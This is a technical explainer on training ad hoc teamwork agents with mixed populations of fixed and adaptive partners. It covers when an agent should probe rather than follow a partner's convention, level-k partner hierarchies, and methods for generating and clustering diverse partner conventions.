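# Training Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents on a Mixed Population of Fixed and Adaptive Partners

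## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners, and what training on fixed partners leaves out

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with partners it has never met, without a chance to agree on a plan beforehand. The agent is a program or a robot, and its partners may be programs, robots or people. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the problem to AI researchers as a formal challenge. It opens with the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers rush over to help. Somebody should phone an ambulance and somebody should check that the victim is breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who speaks which language.

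The agent's eventual partners are not available during training, so developers train it with a population of artificial partners. In most published work, each artificial partner keeps to one way of doing the task, whatever the agent does. Real partners vary more. Some know only one way, while others know several and will switch for a good reason. Two papers from 2026 train agents with adaptive partners, which can switch. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) mixes them with fixed partners, while *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains the final agent on adaptive partners alone.

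Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a chef who joins a professional kitchen. Most of the cooks can chop and sauté, only some can handle a specialised tool, and they already have a division of labour that works. The newcomer can learn that division and fit in, or work differently in the hope that the others will reorganise into something better. The wiser choice depends on what the other cooks know how to do, which the newcomer cannot see. Working differently disrupts the service if the cooks know only one routine, but if they also know a better one, the kitchen stays slower than it could be until someone proposes it.

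The standard assumptions of ad hoc teamwork allow that kind of initiative. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three: the agent has no prior coordination with its teammates, it has no control over them, and everyone shares a common objective. "No control" means that the agent cannot rewrite a teammate's policy, but it can still influence what the teammate does to the extent that the policy responds to the agent's behavior.

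### The basic terms

Researchers usually model the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step $t$, every agent picks an action. The current state $s_t$ and the agents' joint action $a_t$ determine the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ and the probability of each possible next state. All agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. The process is partially observable because each agent sees only its own part of the state.

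A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes an agent's history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The return is the total reward that two policies can expect to collect together over an episode of play:

$$J(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Self-play pairs a policy with a copy of itself, for a return of $J(\pi, \pi)$.

A convention is one of several incompatible ways of doing a task together, such as driving on the right or speaking French. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see every hand but their own and give each other hints. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained one bot that indicates a playable card by its number and another that indicates it by its colour. Each convention works with a partner who shares it.

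The April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* has an exact definition in terms of returns. There Sriraman and colleagues require two policies in the same convention to satisfy

$$J(\pi, \pi') \ge \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \epsilon$$

and two policies in different conventions to satisfy

$$J(\pi, \pi') \le \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \delta, \qquad \delta > \epsilon.$$

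Two policies that share a convention do nearly as well together as the weaker one does with its own copy, while policies that do not share one lose at least $\delta$. Two conventions can be equally good in self-play and still fail together, as left-hand and right-hand driving do. When conventions differ in value, it also matters which one the team adopts. Under these inequalities, no policy can belong to two conventions, because it would have to fail with its own copy. The October 2026 version drops the margins and allows conventions to overlap, so a partner can follow several.

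A fixed partner keeps to one convention whatever the other agent does, though it can still react to that agent, for example by stepping around it when it is in the way. An adaptive partner changes its convention during play in response to the other agent. Its network weights stay frozen, so the switching is part of its trained policy and involves no further learning.

The last definition is the one that training aims at. A best response to a population $\mathcal{P}$ is a policy with the highest average return over partners drawn from it, usually with equal probability:

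$$\pi^* \in \mathrm{BR}(\mathcal{P}) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi, \pi')\big]$$

The agent doesn't know which partner it has drawn and has to infer this from what happens in the episode, so it needs memory. Sriraman and colleagues use an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary of past steps. Identifying the partner takes time, so a best response to a population can score lower with a given partner than a specialist trained for that partner alone.

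### The two-stage recipe

Researchers usually build such an agent by first generating a varied set of partners, then training one agent with memory to play with all of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a very simple version of this method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents in self-play, each starting from a different random seed. The agents never played together during training, so they could develop different arbitrary habits, such as passing an oncoming cook on the left or on the right. Strouse and colleagues also saved each agent at three points (untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained) so that the pool included unskilled partners as well as skilled ones. They then froze the pool and trained a new agent as a best response to it.

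The test used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. With a partner that imitated human play and was absent from training, the team averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode. The average fell to 4.7 when the training pool contained only fully trained partners. In a study with 114 people recruited online, the agent scored higher than one trained with a model of human play, and participants preferred it. Later methods mostly change the first stage, using different ways to make the partners diverse. Researchers still treat the two-stage arrangement as standard. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library that implements many of the field's algorithms, describes it as the "conventional two-stage framework", alongside newer methods that generate partners and train the agent jointly.

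Strouse and colleagues froze the partners so that the agent would have to adapt to them, and described the resulting agent as "prepared to follow the lead of human partners". Sriraman and colleagues consider this a defect because the agent defers to its partner's convention no matter how poor that convention is.

For example, suppose two agents play twenty rounds and earn points only when their actions match. One convention is worth 2 points a round and another is worth 10. The partner always plays the 2-point action. An agent that matches it from the start earns 40 points, while an agent that first tries the 10-point action for three rounds earns 34. When every training partner is fixed, departing from the partner's convention once the agent knows it always loses reward and never changes what the partner does. Reinforcement learning makes actions that lose reward rarer, so the agent learns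 to stop departing from its partner's convention. It never trains with a partner that would switch to the 10-point action after three rounds, leaving seventeen rounds at 10 points each. If it meets such a partner after training, it earns 40 points when it could have earned 170.

Training on a varied population does not guarantee even a good follower. Biswas and colleagues point out that an agent can learn one compromise behaviour that works tolerably with every partner, or can ignore its partner altogether. The argument about fixed partners therefore establishes only that training with them does not reward steering. How well the agent follows depends on the task and on how much the partners differ.

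Stone and colleagues anticipated this when they posed the challenge in 2010. They wrote that an agent with a fixed teammate should learn the teammate's strategy and play the best response, but that the problem becomes complicated once the teammate may adapt. Their example has three slot machines. A "teacher" knows what each machine pays and can use all three. A "learner" can use only the two worse ones and always picks whichever has paid best so far. Alone, the teacher would always play the best machine. With the learner watching, it can make sense for the teacher to accept a lower payoff from a worse machine, because the learner will choose better afterwards. Mirsky and colleagues group later work like this under the heading "leading". Some of these studies assume that the teammate's rule for responding is known, and use dynamic programming to solve simple games exactly.

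### An early sign of the gap

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), published two years before Fictitious Co-Play, gave evidence that people adapt and that a standard agent could not make use of this. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the Overcooked environment that much of the field now uses. They recorded about sixteen games between pairs of people in each of five kitchen layouts and trained a network on them to predict a player's next move. They used this network as the training partner for a new agent, which they compared with agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

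Sixty people then played with the agents, each person with one type. The agent trained on the imitation did better than the self-play types in three of the five layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guessed that this was because real people learned how to get results from an inflexible partner, which the imitation could not do. In one cramped layout, the self-play agents carried soup to the counter by a single route even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear, which helped the self-play agents. The agent trained on the imitation gained less from people adapting, and could not exploit it, because its training partner never adapted.

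This is plausible because the imitation was a feed-forward network with no memory of earlier steps. Nothing the agent did early in a game could affect how the imitation played later, except by changing the kitchen itself. But the imitation took the other player's position as an input, so it could react to somebody in its path. This may be why the agent trained with it was not a pure follower. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent insisted on the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, and usually gave way to the human's choice of route when carrying onions. An agent can apparently learn to get its preferred route by training with a static partner, but learning to change how a partner plays is a very different skill.

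Carroll and colleagues made these observations by watching games and labelled them speculation. Their study did not vary whether the training partner could adapt. They named "humans who learn" as a subject for future work.

### The assumption persists

Seven years later, most training partners are still fixed. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes the teammates in existing work as mostly simple hand-written rules or frozen policies. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (May 2026, revised October), Jing, Li and colleagues test sequence models, the type of network behind language models. Such a model takes the record of play so far as input and should improve as the record grows, with no change to its weights. The benchmark's task definition treats the partner as part of the environment and requires its policy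 to stay the same throughout the interaction.

The stated reason for keeping partners fixed is that if both sides change, it is hard to tell which of them adapted. Fixing the partners is a fair experimental control, but the results suggest that even this restricted problem is too hard for these methods. The models were trained on records of play with 80 partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, then tested with four kinds of hand-written partners. In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged returns of 8.1 and 7.4, while a random agent averaged 7.4. The random agent's score came mostly from partners that could do the job alone. Returns stayed flat as the models gained experience with a partner, and larger models and longer records changed little.

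So these models mostly failed to work out what an unchanging partner was doing. An agent must be able to do this before it can follow a partner well, let alone steer one. The benchmark cannot measure steering, and Jing and colleagues list its fixed partners as a limitation.

### Levels 0, 1 and 2

Researchers who study adaptive partners sort policies into levels, a scheme that comes from experiments on how people reason in games. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) discusses a contest in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all pick 0. Real groups typically average between 20 and 35.

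Their explanation is that people reason a limited number of steps. A step-0 player picks at random, for an average of 50. A step-1 player expects only step-0 players and picks two-thirds of 50, about 33. A step-$k$ player expects a mix of all the lower steps, in their true relative proportions:

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad h < k$$

Here $f$ is the share of players at each step, which Camerer and colleagues model with a Poisson distribution. An average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. With that average, a step-2 player expects 40% step-0 and 60% step-1 players, so the player expects an average guess of 40 and picks about 27. The related level-$k$ model is often applied with each player expecting everyone else to be exactly one level below. The level-2 player then expects an average guess of 33 and picks 22. Levels above 3 are rare in experiments, according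 to *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*.

Cui and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep reinforcement learning in Hanabi, with trained policies in place of human reasoners. Their level-0 policy plays random legal moves so that the levels above have no arbitrary convention to learn. In contrast, the level-0 policies in *ConventionPlay* and *NestRL* are competent, and each follows a particular convention.

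| Work | Level 0 | Level 1 responds to | Level 2 responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues | People choosing at random | Level 0 | A mix of levels 0 and 1 |
| Cui and colleagues, level-$k$ version | A random policy | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| Sriraman and colleagues | Policies each fixed on one convention | Level-0 policies from some of the conventions | Levels 0 and 1 together |
| Biswas and colleagues | Policies each fixed on one convention | A subset of the level-0 policies | Level 1 |

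In the two 2026 works, a policy's level describes which partners it trained against and indicates little about how deeply the network reasons. Level 0 policies are the fixed partners. Level 1 policies are the adaptive partners, each trained on a limited selection of conventions that Sriraman and colleagues call its capability set. Level 2 is the final agent. The two-stage recipe stops at level 1, because a Fictitious Co-Play agent is a best response to fixed partners. *ConventionPlay* and *NestRL* use the same kind of policy as a training partner for the level 2 agent.

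## Why a mixed population rewards both following and steering

When a partner follows a mediocre convention, the agent can either go along with it or probe by playing a better convention for a few rounds to see whether the partner will switch. The better choice depends on how likely the partner is to be adaptive. During training, the share of adaptive partners in the population determines that likelihood.

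The April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman and colleagues) describes the best response to a population as "Bayes-adaptive" because the agent works out who its partner is as it plays. An action that earns nothing immediately can then be worth taking for what the agent will learn from the partner's reaction. The paper compares this to two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others. One of them may try a few languages, notice how well the other copes, and settle on one for the rest of the conversation.

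### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers that appear in neither of the 2026 papers. An agent and its partner play 20 rounds. A round is worth 1 point if both play convention A, 0.4 if both play B, and nothing if they play different conventions. The agent sees that its partner is playing B.

If the agent also plays B, the team earns 8 points. If it instead plays A for the first three rounds, the team earns nothing in those rounds. An adaptive partner then switches to A, and the team earns 17 points in the remaining 17 rounds. A fixed partner stays with B, so the agent returns to B, and the team earns 6.8 points in the remaining rounds. Probing therefore gains 9 points with an adaptive partner and loses 1.2 with a fixed one.

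If $p$ is the probability that the partner is adaptive, probing is better on average when

$$17p + 6.8(1-p) > 8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{1.2}{10.2} \approx 0.12.$$

The agent should probe if it estimates more than about a 12% chance that the partner will switch. This threshold is low because a failed probe gives up only three rounds of payoff from a poor convention, while a successful one improves the payoff in seventeen rounds.

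The same calculation works for any interaction of $T$ rounds, a probe of $m$ rounds, and conventions worth $H$ (the better one) and $L$ (the partner's current one). Following earns $TL$. Probing earns nothing for $m$ rounds, then $H$ or $L$ in each of the rest:

$$(T-m)\big[pH + (1-p)L\big] > TL$$

Subtracting $(T-m)L$ from both sides leaves $p(T-m)(H-L) > mL$, which gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{mL}{(T-m)(H-L)}$$

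The numerator is the reward the team gives up during the probe, and the denominator is the extra reward from spending the remaining rounds on the better convention. If B's reward were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the threshold would rise from 12% to 71%, because the team would give up more reward during the probe and gain less from switching.

Short interactions also raise the threshold. With the original values and $T = 5$, it is $1.2/(2 \times 0.6) = 1$. Even if the partner is certain to switch, probing earns the team only 2 points, the same as following. Probing can do better than following only if the interaction lasts longer than $mH/(H-L)$ rounds, which is 5 rounds when B is worth 0.4 points and 15 rounds when B is worth 0.8.

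### When to give up

The example assumes that three rounds are enough to find out whether the partner will switch, which an agent would also have to learn. Suppose that 30% of partners are adaptive and that an adaptive partner has a 50% chance of switching after each round in which the agent plays A. The chance that the partner is adaptive then falls from 30% to 18% after one round without a switch, 10% after two and 5% after three.

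If the agent plays A for one more round, it loses 0.4 points but gains 0.6 in every remaining round if the partner switches. At this stage of the game, the extra round is worth playing if the chance that the partner is adaptive is above 7% or 8%. The agent should therefore give up after three rounds without a switch. An agent's patience will depend on how quickly its training partners switched, so one trained with fast switchers may give up too early on a slow one.

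The agent can also learn about its partner from seeing it already playing B. An adaptive partner that trained with fixed ones has good reason to wait for the other player to act. Biswas and colleagues found that their adaptive partners committed to a recipe after the fixed partner in 85.5% of episodes, or about six in seven. Suppose half of the population is adaptive, every fixed partner commits immediately, and only one adaptive partner in seven does. A partner that commits immediately then has a 12.5% chance of being adaptive, which is barely enough to justify a probe in the worked example. So even when a population contains many adaptive partners, the agent may have little reason to challenge one that commits immediately.

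### What the agent learns from each population

At the start of a training episode, $p$ is the share of adaptive partners among those the agent might draw. Developers set this share by choosing how many partners of each kind to include and how often the agent meets them. If $p$ is below the threshold, the best response to the population is to follow every partner, even though some would have switched.

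It also matters which conventions the adaptive partners know. For example, suppose a third convention, C, scores 0.7, between A and B. Every partner starts with B, and an adaptive partner switches to another convention it knows after seeing three rounds of it. The table gives the points three strategies earn over 20 rounds.

| Agent's strategy | Partner knows only B | Partner knows B and C | Partner knows A, B and C |
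|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the partner | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Play A throughout | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Try A, then C, then return to B | 5.6 | 9.8 | 17 |

An agent that trains only with fixed partners will learn to follow, because following is the best it can do with each of them.

If every training partner can follow every convention, the agent should play A from the start and keep playing it. The partner will always end up following, so the agent has no reason to pay attention to how it reacts. Biswas and colleagues trained an agent under similar conditions, in a version of Overcooked where every adaptive partner could prepare all three recipes. The agent committed to a recipe before its partner in 79.6% of episodes and stayed with a single recipe in 89%. When the agent led, its partner adopted the same recipe 84% of the time. Leading works well with such partners, but the table shows how much the agent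 would lose by doing the same with a partner that cannot follow.

When partners have different capability sets, the agent must find out which conventions are available. Biswas and colleagues also tested this with partners that could each prepare only some recipes. Their agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted. A partner that could use the ingredient fetched a complementary one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 steps for a partner that could not. In 61% of episodes where the ingredient did not suit the partner, the agent switched to a recipe that did. It completed the dish in 21% of the episodes where it switched and in none where it did not. The agent had learned to test what its partner could do and respond to the result, but it recovered poorly from a wrong first guess.

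That training included no fixed partners, which suggests that limited capability sets are enough to produce probing. Fixed partners are still useful because they teach the agent when to stop. In *ConventionPlay*, every adaptive partner trains on at least two conventions but never on all of them, so with three conventions it can play exactly two. If such a partner is playing B and does not respond to A, it must be able to play C. An agent that trained only with these partners could safely keep playing C until the partner switched, and it might do the same with a fixed partner that will never leave B.

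Once fixed partners are added, a partner that doesn't respond to A may know C, or it may know only B. With 17 rounds left, trying C for three rounds gains 3 points if the partner knows C and loses 1.2 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner knows C is above 29%. This is much higher than the 12% needed for the first probe, because less time remains and C is a smaller improvement. The agent should therefore become more willing to settle as its search goes on.

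Sriraman and colleagues illustrate this kind of search with a task in which two agents must meet at one of several landmarks. In one plotted game with an adaptive partner, their agent headed for the most valuable landmark, then for the second most valuable, and the partner changed course. In another, with a fixed partner, the agent tried for a better landmark and then went to the one its partner had chosen.

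However, trying conventions in order of value is not always the best plan. Suppose that 5% of partners know A and B, 60% know B and C, and 35% know only B. Trying A, then C, then returning to B earns 8.7 points on average. Trying only C before returning to B earns 9.9, because the agent does not waste three rounds on a convention that few partners know. A best response depends on how common each convention is as well as how many points it earns. An agent will try conventions from best to worst only if enough of its training partners know the best ones.

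### The same choice with human partners

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) examines a version of this problem in which a person and a robot carry a table together. The robot may have identified a better direction to move the table, but it has to estimate from the person's actions whether they will go along. It then either guides the person or accepts their preference.

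Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, using a robot arm that people steered by joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each of the 51 participants chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. The robot modeled each person's "adaptability", the probability that they would switch to the goal the robot seemed to be pursuing. It started out unsure of this value and updated its estimate as the person moved the joystick.

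Nikolaidis and colleagues could reproduce the two simpler strategies by changing the model's assumptions. With adaptability set to 0 and both bottles given equal value, the robot always helped with the person's choice, while with adaptability set to 1, it always went for the better bottle. This closely matches the difference between training only with fixed partners and training only with partners that can follow anything. The method differed, though, because they wrote the model of human behaviour by hand and computed the robot's policy from it.

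Of the 16 people who worked with the robot that estimated their adaptability, 12 steered it to the better bottle in at least one of three trials. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot always followed them changed their choice. Participants trusted the estimating robot more than one that always went for the better bottle, and about as much as the follower, with no significant difference between the two. Many people will evidently change a preference when a partner proposes something else, at least when they have little reason to care which bottle goes first.

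The argument also assumes that disagreement lowers the agent's reward, since otherwise the agent has no reason to follow anyone. When two people push a table in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so disagreement itself prevents progress. In the bottle task, only the robot's actions moved the arm. A robot that cared only about the task would have ignored the joystick, so the researchers added a penalty of 0.32 for each step of disagreement. The better bottle was worth only 1 point more than the other, so about three steps of disagreement would cancel the gain.

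### Predictions

One testable prediction of this argument is that steering should bring no benefit when conventions are equally good. The difference $H - L$ is then zero, so no probability is high enough to justify leaving the partner's convention.

This prediction applies only if the partner has already settled on a convention. If both agents have learned to wait for the other, they may never start. Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained only with fixed partners committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes when they met adaptive partners, which led to deadlocks. Waiting earns no reward, so an agent loses nothing by going first, and doing so can help even when all conventions are equally good. An experiment with equally good conventions can therefore separate the benefit of breaking a deadlock from the benefit of finding a better convention. In October 2026, Sriraman and colleagues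 described their results in this case as on par with other methods. But in their matching game with equal payoffs, the *ConventionPlay* agent scored 86 with one set of adaptive partners, while the best alternative scored 72. Because the payoffs were equal, a search for higher ones can't explain this gap, but better handling of partners that wait could.

With fixed partners, the agent should also score lower than a follower would. A failed probe of $m$ rounds loses $mL$ points, which is a fraction $m/T$ of what a follower would have earned (15% in the worked example). The average loss over many fixed partners should be smaller, because some will already be following the best convention and give the agent no reason to probe. The loss in points is also small when the partner's convention is worth little. Sriraman and colleagues report a reduction of 0–5% with fixed partners in the October version,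 where conventions differ in value. If adaptive partners stop responding before the agent has finished probing, the benefit with them should shrink towards this same small loss.

The argument does not show that two steering agents will coordinate with each other. If they agree on which convention is best, both can start with it and match immediately. But suppose they start with different conventions of equal value, and each holds its own for three rounds before switching to the other's. They both switch in the fourth round, so they still fail to match, and they swap again every three rounds after that. The final agent trains only with partners from the levels below it, so it never learns to handle these repeated swaps.

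The evidence on this point is mixed. In the April version, Sriraman and colleagues paired each agent with a copy of itself. In the matching game with unequal payoffs, *ConventionPlay* obtained 60% of the best possible return, while an agent trained with the hierarchy of Cui and colleagues obtained 92%. In the landmark task with unequal payoffs, *ConventionPlay* scored highest of the four methods, but its 65% was barely above the 64% for the hierarchy-trained agent. The problem may be hard to remove entirely, since Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. Loftin and Oliehoek suggested a hierarchy of levels as a way around this, because an agent at one level then has to deal only with the kinds of adaptation found below it.

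Probing should be much less attractive when the agent cannot undo a failed probe. If a failed probe in the worked example left the team with nothing for the rest of the game, the agent would be choosing between a certain 8 points and a probability $p$ of getting 17. The threshold for $p$ would rise from 12% to 47%.

Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, call such moments "points of no return". In their four-agent example, the best joint action yields 20 per round. Two teammates always choose the best reply to what the others did last, but the leading agent doesn't know whether the third is also a simple responder or another capable leader. If it wrongly assumes a simple responder, the two leaders' moves can push the others into a cycle that averages 3.5 per round and that the leaders can't break. If the leading agent is 80% sure that the third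 teammate is a capable leader, treating it as one has an expected long-run value of 16.7 per round, compared with 6.8 for treating it as a simple responder.

These traps were rare in random games. Agmon and colleagues generated ten million payoff tables for four agents with three actions each. In one test, the leading agent assumed that a teammate could use all three actions, when in fact the teammate never used one of them. The team missed its best long-run outcome in 58,990 games, or about 0.6%. When the agent considered four possible types of teammate instead of assuming one, the number fell to 16,829.

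They also showed that a team of two can always get back to the best joint action in this kind of game, so a failed probe there only wastes time. But in a task with physical consequences, even two players can get stuck, for example by putting the wrong ingredient on a shared plate. A probe that is hard to reverse can also impose the agent's choice on its partner. When Nikolaidis and colleagues simulated people who never changed their minds, the robot sometimes detected this only when it was already close to its preferred bottle, and it took that bottle anyway.

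## Generating fixed partners and sorting them into conventions

To build a mixed population, developers need fixed partners that follow different conventions, and they need to know which partners share a convention, because each adaptive partner will train on a chosen few. Reinforcement learning doesn't label policies by convention, so *ConventionPlay* infers the groups from how well the policies score when paired with one another.

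### Training runs, checkpoints and hand-written partners

The simplest way to get varied fixed partners is to repeat self-play with different random seeds. If two copies of a policy happen to match on an action early in training, they earn a reward and repeat that action, so separate runs can settle on different conventions. Sriraman and colleagues train 40 policies this way for a matching game with eight actions, 30 for the landmark task, and 30 for Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object by one of five manufacturing methods. They found that random seeds gave enough variety without methods that deliberately make policies different.

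Varying the random seed doesn't guarantee that self-play will produce every convention. Self-play tends to settle on higher-value conventions, but an agent also needs practice with poor ones to learn when to leave them.

The earlier checkpoints in Fictitious Co-Play vary the partners' skill more than their conventions, since a half-trained policy is often a clumsier version of the finished one. Strouse and colleagues compared using checkpoints with varying the width of the partners' networks and whether they had memory. When paired with an imitation of a human player, the agent averaged 7.0 deliveries after training with varied networks alone and 10.6 with checkpoints alone. Using both gave 9.9, so varied networks did not improve the result once the population had checkpoints. The gap was widest with untrained partners, where the agent averaged 8.6 deliveries with checkpoints and 1.0 without.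 The checkpoints included untrained policies, so the agent had practised with such partners.

Developers can also write fixed partners by hand. For their tests, Sriraman and colleagues wrote policies that always play one action or drive straight to one landmark. In Task-Relay, they instead ran self-play in several variants of the task, each biased towards one manufacturing method. The *JaxAHT* library has hand-written cooks that specialise in onions or plates, and foragers that collect food in a set order. Writing partners by hand ensures that every known convention appears, but developers have to know the conventions first. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, point out that this knowledge is often unavailable or hard to get from experts.

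### Rewarding partners for being different

Several methods reward diversity when training the partners. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) gives a bonus that encourages the population to cover as many states and actions as possible. TrajeDi rewards policies for producing different sequences of states and actions.

Policies can differ in ways that don't matter to a partner. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues call such differences "superficial" and give the example of several teammates that take different routes to the same landmark. An agent that always goes to that landmark does well with all of them, so it never learns to follow a teammate anywhere else.

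Other methods therefore measure diversity by returns. *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) presents one such method, LIPO, which rewards each policy for scoring well with its intended partner and penalises it for scoring well with other policies' partners. LIPO trains all the policies at once, which can make training unstable, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025).

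CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trains the policies one at a time. Each new policy $\pi_n$ maximises

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha \max_{\pi^* \in D_{n-1}} J(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

where $D_{n-1}$ is the set of earlier policies and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Only the most compatible earlier policy counts, so a policy that duplicates one convention can't make up for it by clashing with all the others.

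Penalising compatibility can also produce what Sarkar and colleagues call handshakes. For example, a cook might start each game by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same convention picks it up, and the two cook normally. If the partner leaves the plate there, the cook ruins the game, because training rewards it for low scores with other policies. The cook and this second partner might otherwise have cooked the same way, so their low score does not reflect a different convention.

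CoMeDi discourages this with "mixed-play". Some practice games begin with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switch to ordinary self-play without notice. A strange opening can then lead to a game in which cooperation is rewarded, so the cook can no longer rely on it as a signal to sabotage.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove saboteurs. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) keeps them as possible partners because real teammates might behave that way. The choice could affect whether an agent learns to steer its partners. If a partner ruins the game after one unexpected move, the agent can't safely probe it, so an agent that trains with many such partners has good reason to follow its partner immediately.

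### Conventions that partly work together

BRDiv (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues) trains a best response for each teammate. It rewards high returns when a teammate plays with its own best response and low returns when it plays with another teammate's. A teammate and its best response are separate networks, so they can take different roles.

Rahman, Cui and Stone showed that LIPO and BRDiv can both miss useful conventions. In one of their tasks, two agents each move to a corner of a grid, and their reward depends on which corners they reach:

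| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A population with one policy for each corner has returns of 36 on the diagonal and 48 off it. A population with two policies for A and two for B has returns of 40 both on and off the diagonal. The second population has a higher return on the diagonal and a lower one off it, so LIPO and BRDiv both score it higher, whatever the penalty weight. But an agent trained with it would never practise with a partner heading for C or D.

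Rahman, Cui and Stone's method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed penalty with a set of constraints. Each teammate must score at least a small margin higher with its own best response than with any other best response, and each best response must likewise score higher with its own teammate than with any other teammate. Duplicate policies break these constraints. L-BRDiv learns a separate weight for each constraint. The weight grows while the policies violate the constraint and shrinks towards zero once they satisfy it.

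L-BRDiv was the only one of the three methods to find all four corners. In a foraging task with six possible orders for collecting three objects, it found five orders in three of four runs and four in the other, more than LIPO or BRDiv. When agents earned nothing for choosing different corners, all three methods found every corner. L-BRDiv's added complexity therefore seems most useful when partners following different conventions can still earn some reward together.

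### How the methods compare

*JaxAHT*, published in September 2026, compares many of these methods with equal training budgets. It tries up to 140 settings for each method on each task, then tests the resulting agents with unfamiliar teammates in foraging, Overcooked and a small version of Hanabi.

No method was best on every task. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. ROTATE alternates between training the agent and generating new partners with which the agent does much worse than a best response would. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well, given that researchers designed later methods to overcome its limited diversity. The developers suggest that earlier comparisons may not have controlled computing budgets as carefully.

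This gives some support to *ConventionPlay*'s use of plain random seeds. But the comparison leaves out MEP and LIPO, and some of its test teammates come from CoMeDi, BRDiv and L-BRDiv, which could favour those methods. It also measures only overall returns, so it doesn't separate an agent's ability to follow from its ability to steer.

### Two definitions of a convention

The two versions of *ConventionPlay* define a convention differently. In the April version by Sriraman and colleagues, two policies lose at most $\epsilon$ by playing together if they share a convention, and at least $\delta$ if they don't.

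These rules work only if the policies divide cleanly into groups. Suppose one cook always passes on the left, another always passes on the right, and a third can do either. The third cook works well with each of the others, but those two fail together. No grouping of the three satisfies the rules. For example, if the third cook shares a convention with only the first, it still works too well with the second, who has a different convention.

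The October version describes a system of conventions as a collection of sets that together cover the space of possible policies $\Pi$:

$$\Pi = C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_q$$

The sets can overlap, so the third cook belongs to both conventions. A useful system should let us tell whether two agents are compatible from their conventions alone.

This definition allows for adaptive partners, but it gives no exact test of whether a grouping is correct. In practice, Sriraman and colleagues sort their trained policies into the separate groups that best summarise the measured returns.

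### Finding the groups

The first step is to pair every policy with every other one and record the returns in a cross-play matrix, with $X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$. This invented example has four policies and returns scaled to a maximum of 1:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| P2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| P4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

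P1 and P2 follow one convention, while P3 and P4 follow another that is worth less. The two groups satisfy the April definition with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

*ConventionPlay* has two ways to find such groups automatically. The first, spectral clustering, treats each row as a description of how well a policy does with each partner. It turns the distance between two rows into a similarity:

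$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\lVert X_{i,:} - X_{j,:} \rVert^2\right)$$

The rows for P1 and P2 differ by 0.1 in each of the four columns, so their squared distance is 0.04 and their similarity is 0.96. For P1 and P3, the squared distance is 2.12 and the similarity is 0.12.

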